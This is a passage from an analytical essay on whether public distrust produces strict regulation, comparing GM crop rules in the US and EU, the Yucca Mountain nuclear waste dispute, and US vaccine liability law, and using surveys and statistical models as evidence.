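Americans also had reasons to doubt GM crops. In May 1999 researchers at Cornell University reported that a GM maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars in the laboratory. That year 81% of Americans in a *Time* poll wanted compulsory labels on GM food, and Congress held its first hearings on the subject. Frito-Lay, McDonald's and the baby-food maker Gerber said they would stop buying GM ingredients. In 2000 StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed, was found in taco shells.

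American concern peaked in 2001 and 2002, when a coalition of campaign groups was most active, and then faded, according to Stephan. Americans still trusted the safety of their food and the agencies responsible for it. The FDA promised to review GM foods more closely and write guidelines for voluntary labels, but it did not change its basic approach.

Although Americans had confidence in the agencies, many doubted the food. According to *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion*, a Pew Research Center survey in the mid-2010s found that only 37% of US adults thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 88% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Widespread doubt about a product can thus last for years under lenient rules. This is a problem for any simple version of the view that distrust causes strict rules, though its defenders can reply that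 people demand new rules when they distrust regulators, and Americans still trusted theirs.

Congress passed a national disclosure law in 2016, after Vermont had required labels on GM food. Food companies wanted a single national standard. The new law overrode Vermont's and let companies disclose GM ingredients through a code that shoppers scan with a phone. Public demand for labels had been strong since at least 1999, but Congress acted only when one state's law threatened to disrupt the national market. Europe had acted for a similar reason in the 1980s, when Danish and German laws threatened the single market, but its rules were far stricter.

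### The rules that followed the halt

The European labelling rules are easier to connect to distrust because officials stated their aims. In a 2001 White Paper on how the EU is run, the Commission acknowledged that the public increasingly questioned the content and independence of expert advice, and it directly cited biotechnology and the food scandals. The Commission wanted to restore confidence so that the EU could resume approving GM crops.

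Skogstad interviewed people who took part in the negotiations. The biotechnology companies could accept compulsory labels because they had learned that they couldn't dismiss consumers' fears. Greenpeace and its allies could accept them because they had realised that they would not get a complete ban, but that labels might achieve nearly the same thing by letting shoppers refuse the products.

The reforms of 2002 to 2004 included:

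- a scientific risk assessment of every GM plant and food, which the new European Food Safety Authority would carry out independently of the Commission
- labels on GM food, with records that let officials trace GM products from the farm to the shop
- long-term monitoring of crops after approval.

The EU resumed approvals in 2004, but the reforms did not persuade the governments that opposed GM crops. Member governments could rarely reach a qualified majority for or against a product, so the Commission approved imports on the authority's advice without their agreement. Some governments and environmental groups then questioned the authority's integrity too, arguing that it ignored how little scientists knew about environmental effects.

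In 2006 the World Trade Organization panel ruled that limited data could justify only a short halt. It also rejected the national bans because the EU had already assessed the products. Several countries kept their bans anyway. In 2015 the EU let governments prohibit GM cultivation without having to show a danger to health or the environment, and more than half banned it in all or part of their territory.

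On this account, the 1990 law, Directive 90/220, may also have helped produce the later distrust. Ely and colleagues argue that by treating GM organisms as unknown and risky, it gave campaigners an opening to turn vague worries into objections that officials had to answer. They cite a similar argument that labels created new opportunities for public debate and consumer pressure. A "genetically modified" label may reassure shoppers that they have a choice or suggest that there is something to avoid.

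### Whether people distrust regulators because they reject GM food

Surveys from many countries show that people who trust regulators are more willing to accept GM food. There are two main explanations. The first, which Siegrist's Swiss study supported, is that trust changes how people see the food's risks and benefits, and this makes them more willing to accept it. The second, which extends the affect heuristic to trust, is that people's answers about risk, benefit and trust all express one general feeling about GM food.

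Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared the two explanations using three sets of data on the British public. Their results favoured the second, that trust in regulators reflected how acceptable people found GM food rather than causing it. People's general feeling about GM food accounted for a large part of the relationship between trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptance.

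A shared feeling can produce a strong correlation between two things that don't affect each other. Suppose that people's general liking for GM food has a correlation of 0.7 with trust in regulators and −0.7 with perceived risk, and that nothing else connects trust and risk. Trust and risk will then have a correlation of

0.7 × (−0.7) = −0.49

The correlation between trust and fear would disappear among people who like GM food equally, so it does not by itself show that trust makes people less afraid.

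But the link would also disappear if trust had shaped people's liking for GM food in the first place. Someone who lost faith in officials during the mad cow scandal might have come to dislike GM food for that reason, then judged its risks according to that dislike, and the survey results would be the same. A survey taken at one time can cast doubt on the idea that trust affects acceptance by changing estimates of risk, but it can't show where people's first impressions came from.

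The 2003 experiment by Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl found that people's existing attitudes determined how far they trusted a source. Because the researchers chose which source to name, the experiment avoids part of this problem and is stronger evidence that rejection can produce distrust. But the participants had formed their attitudes before the experiment began, and the researchers tested trust in whoever supplied a leaflet, not in the company that made the seed.

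Both studies looked at people who had already heard a lot about GM food. Stephan cites research suggesting that trust in institutions predicts attitudes less well as an issue becomes more political. Perhaps trust matters most when a technology is new and people have nothing else to judge it by, and matters less once they have chosen a side. Siegrist could then be right about one stage of a controversy, and Poortinga and Pidgeon about another.

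Distrust may also affect what people buy instead of GM food. *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments?* reviews earlier studies and reports that people who distrust public authorities are more accepting of organic and local food. Those shoppers can avoid GM food without asking for a new law, which is another reason not to treat rejection of a product as demand for regulation.

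### The 2026 regulation as a test

On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted its first major relaxation of these rules. If distrust keeps the rules strict, trust should have risen beforehand.

The change concerns new genomic techniques, mainly gene editing. In July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited organisms fall under the GMO directive, so a company with a gene-edited wheat had to follow the same procedure as one with a conventional GM crop. The Parliament and the national governments reached a provisional deal on the change in December 2025. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) gives the law's number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1388.

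The regulation sorts the plants into two categories, which the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) summarises:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | More extensive or complex changes |
| Before sale | Officials verify that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorisation under GMO law |
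| Labels | On seed bags, with a public database of varieties | Full GMO labelling and tracing |
| National bans on growing | No | Yes |
| Organic farming | Not allowed | Not allowed |

A plant cannot be in category 1 if its edits make it tolerate a weedkiller or produce a known insecticide, however small the edits are. The European Parliament asked for this exclusion, according to its *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Weedkiller tolerance and one form of insect resistance account for 99% of the area planted with GM crops, according to Ely and colleagues. The regulation therefore does not ease the rules for the crops that Europeans fought over in the 1990s. Older GM methods that add genes from unrelated species also remain under the old law. Gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no simplified route to approval, according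 to Regnault-Roger and colleagues.

The evidence on whether attitudes softened before the reform is mixed. According to *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide*, the share of Europeans with a reluctant attitude to GM food fell from 86% in 1999 to 66% in 2010 and 60% in 2019. This suggests that attitudes softened slowly, mostly long before the reform. But Stephan reports from the Commission's surveys that the share with a positive view of GM food fell from 27% in 2005 to 23% in 2010, even though trust in the biotechnology industry rose over the same period.

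Europeans objected to GM food, not to biotechnology in general. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports that in 2010, 53% expected biotechnology and genetic engineering to improve life over the next twenty years, and only 20% expected them to make it worse. The objection to GM food persists in some countries. In Poland, resistance is strongest when genetic modification involves food, and people's reasons include a lack of trust in the companies, according to *Public perception and acceptance of biotechnology in agriculture*.

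People may nonetheless view edited plants differently. In a survey of 2,016 Norwegian consumers, 68% were positive about gene editing to reduce pesticide use and crop losses, but Norway is outside the EU and the question named a benefit. In an older comparison of French and American consumers, 77% of Americans accepted adding a gene from the same kind of plant, one of the mildest changes, but only about 38% of the French did.

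The interests-and-institutions view offers a simpler explanation. In the 1990s supermarkets and many farmers stopped supporting the seed companies, whereas this time the food industry was largely united. ISAAA, which promotes biotechnology, reports in *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) that thirty European organisations from across the food chain welcomed the regulation. This is roughly what Bernauer and Meins's theory would predict. Governments had also heard for years that other countries were already selling edited crops.

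People who think distrust led to the strict rules can point to the regulation's exceptions. Parliament kept the strict rules for the traits with the worst reputation and kept gene editing out of organic farming. A statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) still accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The European Parliament also recorded objections from the Cypriot and Hungarian parliaments, which thought the proposal took decisions away from national governments.

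The regulation counts against the claim that rules relax only after trust in developers recovers, because the reluctant majority of 2019 had not become trusting by any available measure. Politicians may be able to relax rules once the public stops paying attention, and gene editing has never caused alarm like that of 1999. The regulation won't apply until two years after it enters into force, so nobody yet knows how shoppers will react. Food from category 1 plants will carry no special label. Unlabelled soya caused much of the anger in 1996, and a scandal over edited food could produce the same complaint.

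### Evidence that would settle the order

The missing evidence on the 1990 law is mostly in archives. Danish and German polls from the 1980s might show whether people distrusted the companies or only the technique. Ministry papers could show whether officials were responding to voters, to Green parties or to scientists in their own departments. If Danish officials wrote the first law before most Danes had an opinion, distrust of developers can't have been the main cause.

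To test whether distrust caused the halt, historians could rank countries by how far trust in regulators fell between 1995 and 1998 and compare the ranking with the dates of the national bans. If distrust was the cause, the countries with the largest falls should have acted first. Austria's early ban and the absence of a British one suggest that they didn't, but a proper test would need surveys that asked the same trust question in every country and year.

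Finding out which comes first in people's minds requires interviewing the same people at least twice. Researchers would measure trust in the developer and acceptance of the product each time, then estimate

acceptance₂ = a × acceptance₁ + b × trust₁

trust₂ = c × trust₁ + d × acceptance₁

where 1 and 2 stand for the first and second interviews. If b is large and d is close to zero, earlier trust predicts later acceptance and the distrust-as-cause view gains support. If d is large and b is close to zero, people come to distrust the makers of products they already dislike, which would resemble Poortinga and Pidgeon's finding about trust in regulators. A scandal that affects both could still mislead researchers, so they would need more than two rounds of interviews and separate questions about companies and regulators.

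Gene-edited food is a good opportunity to do this, because few Europeans have chosen a side and the new rules will apply only from mid-2028. The first interviews would have to happen before the food goes on sale.

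## Was it companies or the state that people distrusted? Nuclear waste in Nevada

People who distrust a seed company can ask the government to restrict it. Nevadans who distrusted the US Department of Energy, the developer of the Yucca Mountain repository, had no such easy remedy, because the agencies that would check its work were also federal. The view that distrust leads to strict rules assumes that people trust some regulator more than they trust the developer, which may not have been true in Nevada.

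### How the government settled on one site

Until the mid-1970s a single federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. In 1970 it chose an abandoned salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, as the likely site of the country's first repository. State geologists objected because water might reach the waste through old oil and gas wells near the mine, and because a nearby salt company had pumped water underground and couldn't say where much of it had gone. Kansans' doubts about the federal experts proved justified, and the commission gave up the site in 1972.

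Congress tried to make the next search fairer with the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. The Department of Energy would compare several sites, and most people expected one repository in the West and another in the East. The governor or legislature of the chosen state could object, but a simple majority in each house of Congress could override the objection. Power companies would pay for the work through a fee on nuclear electricity, and the department would start taking their waste by 1998.

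In 1986 the Department of Energy narrowed its western search for a nuclear waste repository to sites in Nevada, Texas and Washington state, and suspended its eastern search. In December 1987 Congress told it to stop work in Texas and Washington too, leaving only the Nevada site, in a law that Nevadans called the "Screw Nevada" bill.

*Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* describes how Nevada resisted. In June 1989 the legislature made it illegal for anyone to store high-level waste in the state. The attorney general declared that this amounted to the veto allowed by the 1982 act, and the governor told state agencies to ignore the Department of Energy's applications for the permits it needed to study Yucca Mountain. A federal appeals court ruled against the state in September 1990, and the Supreme Court let the ruling stand, but the dispute had delayed the department by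 more than a year.

In 2002 President George W. Bush recommended the Yucca Mountain site and Governor Kenny Guinn objected. Congress overrode Guinn, by 306 votes to 117 in the House and 60 to 39 in the Senate. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008. Two years later, under President Obama, it tried to withdraw the application. Licensing judges at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied the request, but the commission suspended its review in 2011 anyway.

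In 2013 a court ordered the commission to resume its review with the little money it had left. The commission's staff concluded that the design met the rules for isolating the waste after closure, but recommended against construction because the department lacked rights to some of the land and water. Nevada had filed more than 200 technical objections, and no judge has ruled on whether they are right.

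### Whom Nevadans trusted

In the autumn of 1989, interviewers telephoned 500 people across Nevada. About 69% said they would vote against a repository at Yucca Mountain and 14% for it. By March 1991 opposition had risen to 80%.

Interviewers also asked how far people trusted various officials and institutions to do what was right about the repository. People trusted the governor of Nevada most and the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Congress least. Between 1989 and 1991 trust in the governor and the state legislature rose strongly, while trust in the department and the commission fell. Trust in the president also rose in the 1991 interviews, which took place just after the Gulf War, so Nevadans had not lost trust in everyone in Washington.

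Nevadans did trust their state government, but it had no legal power to regulate the repository. About 74% said the state should keep fighting to block the project even if that meant turning down federal benefits.

Slovic, Layman and Flynn (1991), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste*, compared how people would vote with whether they agreed that the department would promptly disclose any accidents or serious problems:

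| Trust in the department to disclose problems | Would vote for the repository | Would vote against | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 8% | 92% | 204 |
| Somewhat disagree | 14% | 86% | 118 |
| Neutral | 33% | 67% | 6 |
| Somewhat agree | 35% | 65% | 63 |
| Strongly agree | 67% | 33% | 21 |

Opposition fell steeply as trust rose, but nearly two-thirds of the people who somewhat trusted the department still opposed the repository. If everyone in the table had voted as that group did, opposition would have fallen from about 83% to 65%, and Nevada would still have rejected the site.

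Distrust of the department was also common outside Nevada. In a national survey the same autumn, 68% of Americans disagreed that the department would disclose problems promptly, compared with roughly 77% of Nevadans. That gap is too small to explain why Nevadans resisted so much harder than other Americans. They resisted because Congress had picked their state, and distrust probably made them less willing to accept that decision.

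### What money could and couldn't buy

Economists often suggest paying people to accept a hazardous facility. Kunreuther and colleagues tested this idea on their 1,001 Nevadans and a national sample of 1,201 people. They compared a benefit-cost model, in which people accept a repository if the payment outweighs the harm they expect, with a risk-perception model, in which people decide mainly by how serious the danger seems.

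The risk-perception model fitted better. Some respondents heard an offer of $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 a year for 20 years, and none of these sums reduced opposition significantly. The largest offer totaled $100,000 per recipient, a large sum in the late 1980s. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that compensation might help only once people believe the risks are minimal and the site suitable. They recommended strict federal standards, some local control over the repository's operation, and a return to the 1982 procedure for comparing sites.

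Hypothetical offers are a weak test, because respondents may refuse in protest or take a large offer as a sign that the danger is large. But the result agrees with a model of the 1989 survey data in *A Structural Model Analysis of Public Opposition to a High-Level Radioactive Waste Facility* (Flynn, Mertz and colleagues, 1991), published in revised form in 1992 as *Trust as a determinant of opposition to a high-level radioactive waste repository*.

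A structural model treats attitudes such as trust as hidden quantities, estimates each from several survey questions, and then estimates how strongly each is linked to the others. Flynn and colleagues used the 291 people who had answered every relevant question. They proposed that four things affect opposition:

- **Trust** in the department to manage the repository.
- **Perceived risk**, which they measured by how likely people thought various accidents were and by how good or bad their first mental image of a repository was.
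- **Ordinary economic benefits**, meaning new jobs and public revenue.
- **Stigma**, meaning harm to Nevada's reputation and the loss of tourists.

The link from trust to perceived risk was −0.82, meaning that someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average would typically perceive risks 0.82 standard deviations below average. Trust had no significant direct link to opposition, so in this model it affects opposition by changing how dangerous people think the repository is. Higher perceived risk raises opposition both directly and by making people worry about stigma.

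Most people expected the repository to bring some jobs and revenue, but this made no significant difference. That is less surprising given that, even at its peak, the repository would have employed perhaps 0.5% as many people as Nevada's visitor economy. A casino worker in Las Vegas could reasonably oppose the repository to protect her job, even if she had no opinion about the department's honesty.

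The State of Nevada commissioned much of this research while it was fighting the project. Easterling and Kunreuther write that they joined a team the state had hired in 1986 to estimate the repository's social and economic effects. The state had an interest in evidence that Nevadans were alarmed and that tourists might stay away. However, a Department of Energy grant paid for the structural model, and the national survey found almost as much distrust as the Nevada one. The state's funding is therefore more of a reason to doubt the predictions about tourism than to doubt the finding that people distrusted the department.

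### The record of the weapons sites

The department and the agencies it replaced in 1977 had been making nuclear weapons for decades. Slovic, Flynn and Layman argue that the handling of the resulting waste did much to create the distrust. Leaks from the weapons plants had contaminated so much land and water that experts expected the clean-up to cost more than $150 billion over 30 years. In 1990 Americans learned that the plant at Hanford, in Washington state, had released large amounts of radiation in the 1940s and 1950s.

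Nevadans could also judge the federal government by its nuclear testing in their state. It exploded about 100 nuclear bombs above ground at the Nevada Test Site, next to Yucca Mountain, between 1951 and 1962. Officials told people living nearby that the fallout would not harm them. In 1990 Congress apologised to those who had become ill and set up a fund to compensate them.

This strongly supports the view that the distrust was earned. The department had managed radioactive waste badly for forty years, and it was asking Nevadans to believe it could manage such waste for thousands. It was responsible for the weapons record, whereas seed companies had nothing to do with mad cow disease. In November 1989 the department offered a new organisational chart and a promise of better science. Slovic, Flynn and Layman thought it naive to expect these to restore confidence. In an early version of Slovic's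 asymmetry principle, they compared the department to a bookkeeper caught embezzling, whom a hundred honest actions would hardly redeem.

But they inferred that the weapons record caused the distrust, and they report no survey in which people were asked why they distrusted the department. In 1975, after the tests above ground had ended, the Nevada legislature asked the federal government to consider storing nuclear waste at the test site because it would bring jobs, which doesn't fit the explanation well. Much of the damaging information came out later, though, which may explain the change of mind.

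Opposition was weakest in Nye County, which contains both the test site and Yucca Mountain. There, 43% would have voted against the repository and 37% for it. Many residents had worked at the test site or knew people who had. *Nuclear Waste Facility Siting and Local Opposition* (O'Hare, 2011), a report for the presidential commission on nuclear waste, notes that opposition within Nevada rose with distance from the mountain. People who had lived alongside the government's nuclear work distrusted the project less than people who mostly knew about it from the news. They may have understood the work better or depended on it for a living.

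### Whether trust explains much of the fear

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has argued that researchers greatly exaggerate the importance of trust. He found that trust and perceived risk usually have a correlation of only about −0.3, which means trust accounts for about 9% of the variation in how dangerous people think a technology is. Sjöberg thinks perceived risk depends more on people's belief that there are limits to what science knows. Even an honest, competent expert can fail to foresee what groundwater will do in 5,000 years.

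The −0.82 from Nevada would mean that trust accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. Much of the difference between that result and his figure comes from how researchers measure the attitudes. Slovic, Layman and Flynn also published a table comparing answers to a question about trust in the department with answers to one about whether lorries or trains carrying the waste would have accidents. The correlation in that table works out at about −0.32, almost exactly what Sjöberg would expect.

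Both numbers can be right if single questions are poor measures of attitudes. Suppose that only 39% of the variation in answers to each question reflects the attitude behind it, and the rest is noise. A true correlation of −0.82 would then appear as

−0.82 × 0.39 = −0.32

Sjöberg's figure would therefore underestimate how closely the attitudes are connected. But Flynn's is probably too high, because half of the measure of perceived risk was people's rating of their first image of a repository, which about 79% rated very negative. Someone who loathes nuclear waste will give a negative image and is likely to distrust whoever wants to bury it nearby, so part of the −0.82 may be a general dislike that affects both answers. Poortinga and Pidgeon reached a similar conclusion about GM food. The model also assumes that trust affects perceived risk, but a model in which perceived risk affects trust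 might fit the data about as well.

A word-association exercise gives Sjöberg some further support, because people mostly thought of the waste rather than the department. Interviewers asked 3,334 people in Nevada, California, Phoenix and the country as a whole what first came to mind about an underground nuclear waste repository. Of the 10,000 responses, more than 56% were negative, with "dangerous", "danger", "death" and "pollution" the most common, and only 37 were "safe". Just 32 were criticisms of the decision-makers or the process, although Slovic, Layman and Flynn think that words such as "stupid" also expressed distrust. The exercise asked about a repository, though, rather than the people who would run it, so it would naturally understate distrust.

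Sjöberg is probably right that a more trustworthy department would still have faced a frightened public. The best evidence is the people who somewhat trusted it but would have voted no anyway. But *Public opposition to the siting of the high-level nuclear waste repository*, an analysis of separate Nevada data from 1988, found a strong relationship between political trust and perceived risk, so trust probably mattered too.

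### Nevada's power in Congress

Nevada's influence in Washington explains the dates better than trust does. In 1987 Nevada had two of the 435 members of the House, while the Speaker, Jim Wright, came from Texas and the majority leader, Tom Foley, came from Washington state. Congress removed both their states from the list, leaving only Nevada.

By 2007 Nevada's Harry Reid was Senate majority leader and had considerable control over what the Senate voted on. Nevada had also become a state that either party could win in a presidential election, and Barack Obama promised in his 2008 campaign to oppose the repository. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended its review under a chairman who had once worked for Reid. Most Nevadans had distrusted the department since at least 1989, but the project kept moving for twenty years and stopped only when the state gained the power to stop it.

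Reid's rank alone doesn't explain the project's failure, however. He was already the Senate's second-ranking Democrat in 2002, when his party controlled the chamber, and he still lost by 21 votes. The project didn't recover after he retired in January 2017 either. The Trump administration asked for money to restart licensing, and in 2018 the House voted 340 to 72 for a bill to revive the project, but the Senate never voted on it. Republicans were defending a vulnerable Senate seat in Nevada that year, and in 2020 President Trump dropped his support for the site.

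This account assumes that Nevada's politicians wanted to stop the repository, and nearly all of them did, in both parties. With 70–80% of voters opposed, they had little to gain from supporting it. Fear, distrust and worry about tourism made the opposition so one-sided, and the state's position in Congress and in presidential elections determined when it succeeded. The interests-and-institutions view predicts roughly this, but it would not have predicted that thousands of construction jobs would win over so few politicians.

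### Why the result was paralysis

Federal rules did get stricter in one respect. The EPA had originally limited the radiation people could receive from the repository for its first 10,000 years. Nevada sued, and in 2004 a federal court rejected that period because the National Academy of Sciences had advised a longer one. In 2008 the EPA extended the limits to a million years, but this did not reduce Nevada's opposition.

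You would expect this if people distrust the regulator as well as the developer. A stricter limit reassures only those who believe that someone will enforce it, and Nevadans trusted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about as little as they trusted the department. They wanted the state to have a veto, not better federal supervision of the repository.

The 1982 act gave the state a veto that Congress could override, and the state could cause delay in many other ways, such as refusing permits, withholding water, suing and filing objections. John O'Leary, a former department official, thought the federal government had little chance against "all the things a determined state can do". Courts would strike down each obstacle, but the process would take years. O'Hare adds that an unusual number of federal agencies also had the power to intervene, and that several had shown they were willing to use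 it.

Deadlock also suited most politicians. Power companies can keep spent fuel at their reactors in dry casks made of steel and concrete, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered safe for at least a century as early as 1990, so a late repository caused no emergency. The cost fell mainly on taxpayers, because courts made the government compensate power companies after it missed the 1998 deadline. It has now paid them more than $10 billion. Few taxpayers know about this, and almost none would change their vote over it, for the reasons collective action theory gives.

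The effect of distrust depended on what happened when officials did nothing. When European governments stopped deciding on GM crops, the seeds stayed off the market, which was most of what campaigners wanted. When Congress stopped funding Yucca Mountain, Nevadans also got what they wanted, but the waste stayed near some 70 other communities that had never agreed to keep it permanently.

### The search moves to other states

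In 2026 the federal government changed its approach, and the Department of Energy invited states to apply to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could make fuel, reprocess it, run new reactors and dispose of waste. Twenty-six states sent in 28 applications, according to the department's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026). In July the department signed preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho. It said a campus could attract up to $50 billion of investment and create nearly 25,000 jobs. On 3 December it chose Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to begin drafting host agreements (Patel, *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*, 2026).

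By then the country had more than 95,000 tonnes of nuclear waste, according to Patteson's *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* (2026). Yucca Mountain was still the only site the law allowed for a permanent repository, so Congress would probably have to change the law before a campus could bury commercial spent fuel. In August, Nevada's Democratic senators introduced a bill to rule out the mountain permanently. Their aim now matches the White House's (Portuondo, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*, 2026). Opposition in the state is no longer quite unanimous. In *Why a Nevada congressional candidate is pro-Yucca Mountain*, Racker, Mueller and colleagues (2026) interviewed a Republican who campaigned for the site.

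The competition among states may not refute the finding that money can't buy acceptance. Portuondo's *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home* (2026) reports that pairing waste with new nuclear projects is wearing down political resistance, but the states volunteered, and some already have a nuclear industry. Tennessee and Idaho have large federal nuclear laboratories, so many of their residents may resemble those of Nye County more than those of Las Vegas. The states are also being offered far more than the jobs the repository offered Nevada.

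Governors don't always represent public opinion, either. In *Catching the Nuclear Waste Hot Potato* (2026), Cherokee activist Pam Kingfisher objects that Oklahoma's governor volunteered the state without its people's agreement. Nevada's legislature also welcomed nuclear waste in 1975, long before anyone had chosen a site.

The campuses offer a chance to separate the explanations, if researchers survey all five states now and again once the department names exact locations:

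- If the department's record is what matters, trust in it should already be low in all five, and opposition should be strongest where people know most about the weapons sites.
- If people object to having the waste forced on them, opposition should stay low in states that can still withdraw, and rise quickly if the federal government removes that choice.
- If Sjöberg is right, even people who trust the department should become opposed once a site is near them, and they should say that nobody can know what will happen over such long periods.
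- If political power decides the outcome, projects should survive or fail according to each state's influence in Washington, however its residents feel.

Old polls from Texas and Washington state, which were on the list until December 1987, could help too. If trust in the department recovered there while it fell in Nevada, being chosen caused much of the distrust. If trust stayed low in all three states, the weapons record is the better explanation.

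Distrust of the Department of Energy was not enough to stop a repository in New Mexico. Since 1999 the department has buried waste from nuclear weapons production there, deep in a salt bed at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. It had the same record in New Mexico as in Nevada, but the nearby town of Carlsbad wanted the plant, the state had regulatory powers over it, and one of New Mexico's senators was a powerful supporter. Because these advantages came together, this case can't show which of them mattered most.

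## Does distrust always make rules stricter? Vaccines

On the distrust-as-cause view, people who distrust a developer should end up with stricter rules for it. On the interests-and-institutions view, the result should depend on who is organised and who takes the decision, so the same distrust could produce quite different rules. Vaccines are a good test because governments have responded to distrust in at least five ways:

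| Place and date | What people distrusted | What the state did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1955 | One company's polio vaccine, and federal checks on it | Tightened testing | Stricter for makers |
| United States, 1986 | The whooping-cough vaccine and its makers | Created a liability shield and a compensation fund | More lenient for makers |
| Japan, 2013 | The HPV vaccine and the health ministry | Stopped recommending the vaccine | Legal and free, but hardly used |
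| France, 2018 | Vaccines, drug companies and health officials | Raised the number of compulsory vaccines from 3 to 11 | Stricter for parents |
| United States, since 2025 | Drug companies and official advisers | Replaced the advisers and tried to shorten the childhood schedule | More lenient for parents, if the changes survive in court |

### The Cutter incident

In April 1955 the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which contained virus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. Within weeks, doctors reported paralysis in children who had received vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories in California. Some of Cutter's batches contained live virus, which gave about 40,000 children polio. Most cases were mild, but about 200 children were paralysed and 10 died.

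Federal officials were also at fault. Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had found live virus in Cutter's samples before the vaccine went on sale, and her superiors did not act on her warning. After the deaths, the Surgeon General halted polio vaccination while officials inspected every maker. The government required more sensitive tests for live virus and turned the small NIH laboratory that oversaw vaccines into a much larger division.

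Distrust probably had little to do with this result, even though the view that distrust causes stricter rules predicts it. Officials acted within weeks, before anyone had organised a campaign, because the vaccine was paralysing children and the fault was fixable. Parents came back to the vaccine, and US polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to fewer than 1,000 in 1962.

The lawsuits had a longer-lasting effect. In 1958 a California jury decided that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to pay, because selling the vaccine implied a promise that it was safe. Vaccine makers now knew they could lose a case even if they had taken reasonable care.

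### The whooping-cough scare and the makers' withdrawal

In April 1982 a Washington television station broadcast *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, a documentary about children whose parents blamed brain damage on DTP, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Some of the parents founded a group called Dissatisfied Parents Together.

The pertussis part of the vaccine, which contained whole killed bacteria, often caused fever and occasionally a seizure. The seizures were frightening but rarely did lasting harm. A British study had estimated that the vaccine caused permanent brain damage about once in 310,000 doses, but later reviews found that the evidence did not support even this. In 2006 researchers tested 14 people whose brain damage doctors had blamed on the vaccine, and 11 had a genetic mutation that causes a severe form of epilepsy. The vaccine may have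 triggered their first seizure, but they would have become ill without it.

British parents had reacted to a similar scare in the 1970s by refusing the vaccine. Coverage fell from about 80% to about 30%, and large epidemics followed. American parents mostly kept vaccinating, partly because schools required it, and those who blamed the vaccine sued its makers. The US Supreme Court later recounted that people filed nine lawsuits over DTP between 1978 and 1981 and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers stopped selling it. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Production problems at Lederle led to a shortage in 1984, and the CDC asked doctors to postpone older children's boosters to save doses for babies.

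Suppose a company sells 15 million doses a year and makes ten cents on each. It earns $1.5 million a year, so a single $15 million verdict equals ten years' profit. The company faces this risk even if its vaccine never injured anyone, because a jury might believe that it did. Raising the price helps only up to a point. Lederle's price rose from a few cents to around $11 a dose by 1986, mostly to cover lawsuits.

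Stricter rules for the makers would therefore have made the shortage worse. Congress had faced the same problem in 1976, when insurers refused to cover a new swine flu vaccine and the federal government took on the liability. In 1986 Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which restricted lawsuits against the makers and set up a public fund for injured children.

The Act also met some of the parents' demands by requiring doctors to give families written information about the risks and report certain reactions to the government. Dissatisfied Parents Together had helped to negotiate the Act, so its liability shield was a bargain between manufacturers, paediatricians and people who distrusted the vaccine.

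### How the compensation programme works

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program began taking claims in 1988. A claim goes through these steps:

1. **Claim.** The family files a petition against the health secretary, not the company, usually within three years of the first symptom. The injury must generally have lasted more than six months or been fatal.
2. **Medical review.** Government doctors assess the claim, and Justice Department lawyers represent the health secretary.
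3. **Injury table.** A federal table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine. If the injury matches, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Otherwise the family must show that the vaccine probably caused the injury.
4. **Special court.** A "special master", a judge who hears only vaccine cases, decides the claim without a jury. Many claims end in a settlement instead.
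5. **Payment.** The fund covers medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It usually pays the family's lawyers even if the family loses.
6. **Right to sue.** A family that rejects the result can sue the maker, but only on limited grounds.

Vaccine buyers pay for the fund through an excise tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. A dose against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) therefore carries a tax of $2.25.

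By 2026 the programme had decided 25,652 claims and compensated 12,588 of them, or 49%, paying about $5.5 billion in total. Malone's *Congress Gave Big Pharma Immunity. Vaccine Victims Got the Bill* (2026) credits these figures to the federal agency that runs the programme.

More than 5,000 of the unsuccessful claims blamed vaccines for autism, and the special masters rejected every test case because the scientific evidence was against them. Without those claims, the compensation rate would be about 61%. Payment doesn't show that a vaccine caused an injury, since the government often settles without accepting that it did. Many recent claims are for shoulder injuries caused by injecting too high on the arm, not by what is in the vaccine. The programme has compensated roughly one person for every million doses.

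### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth

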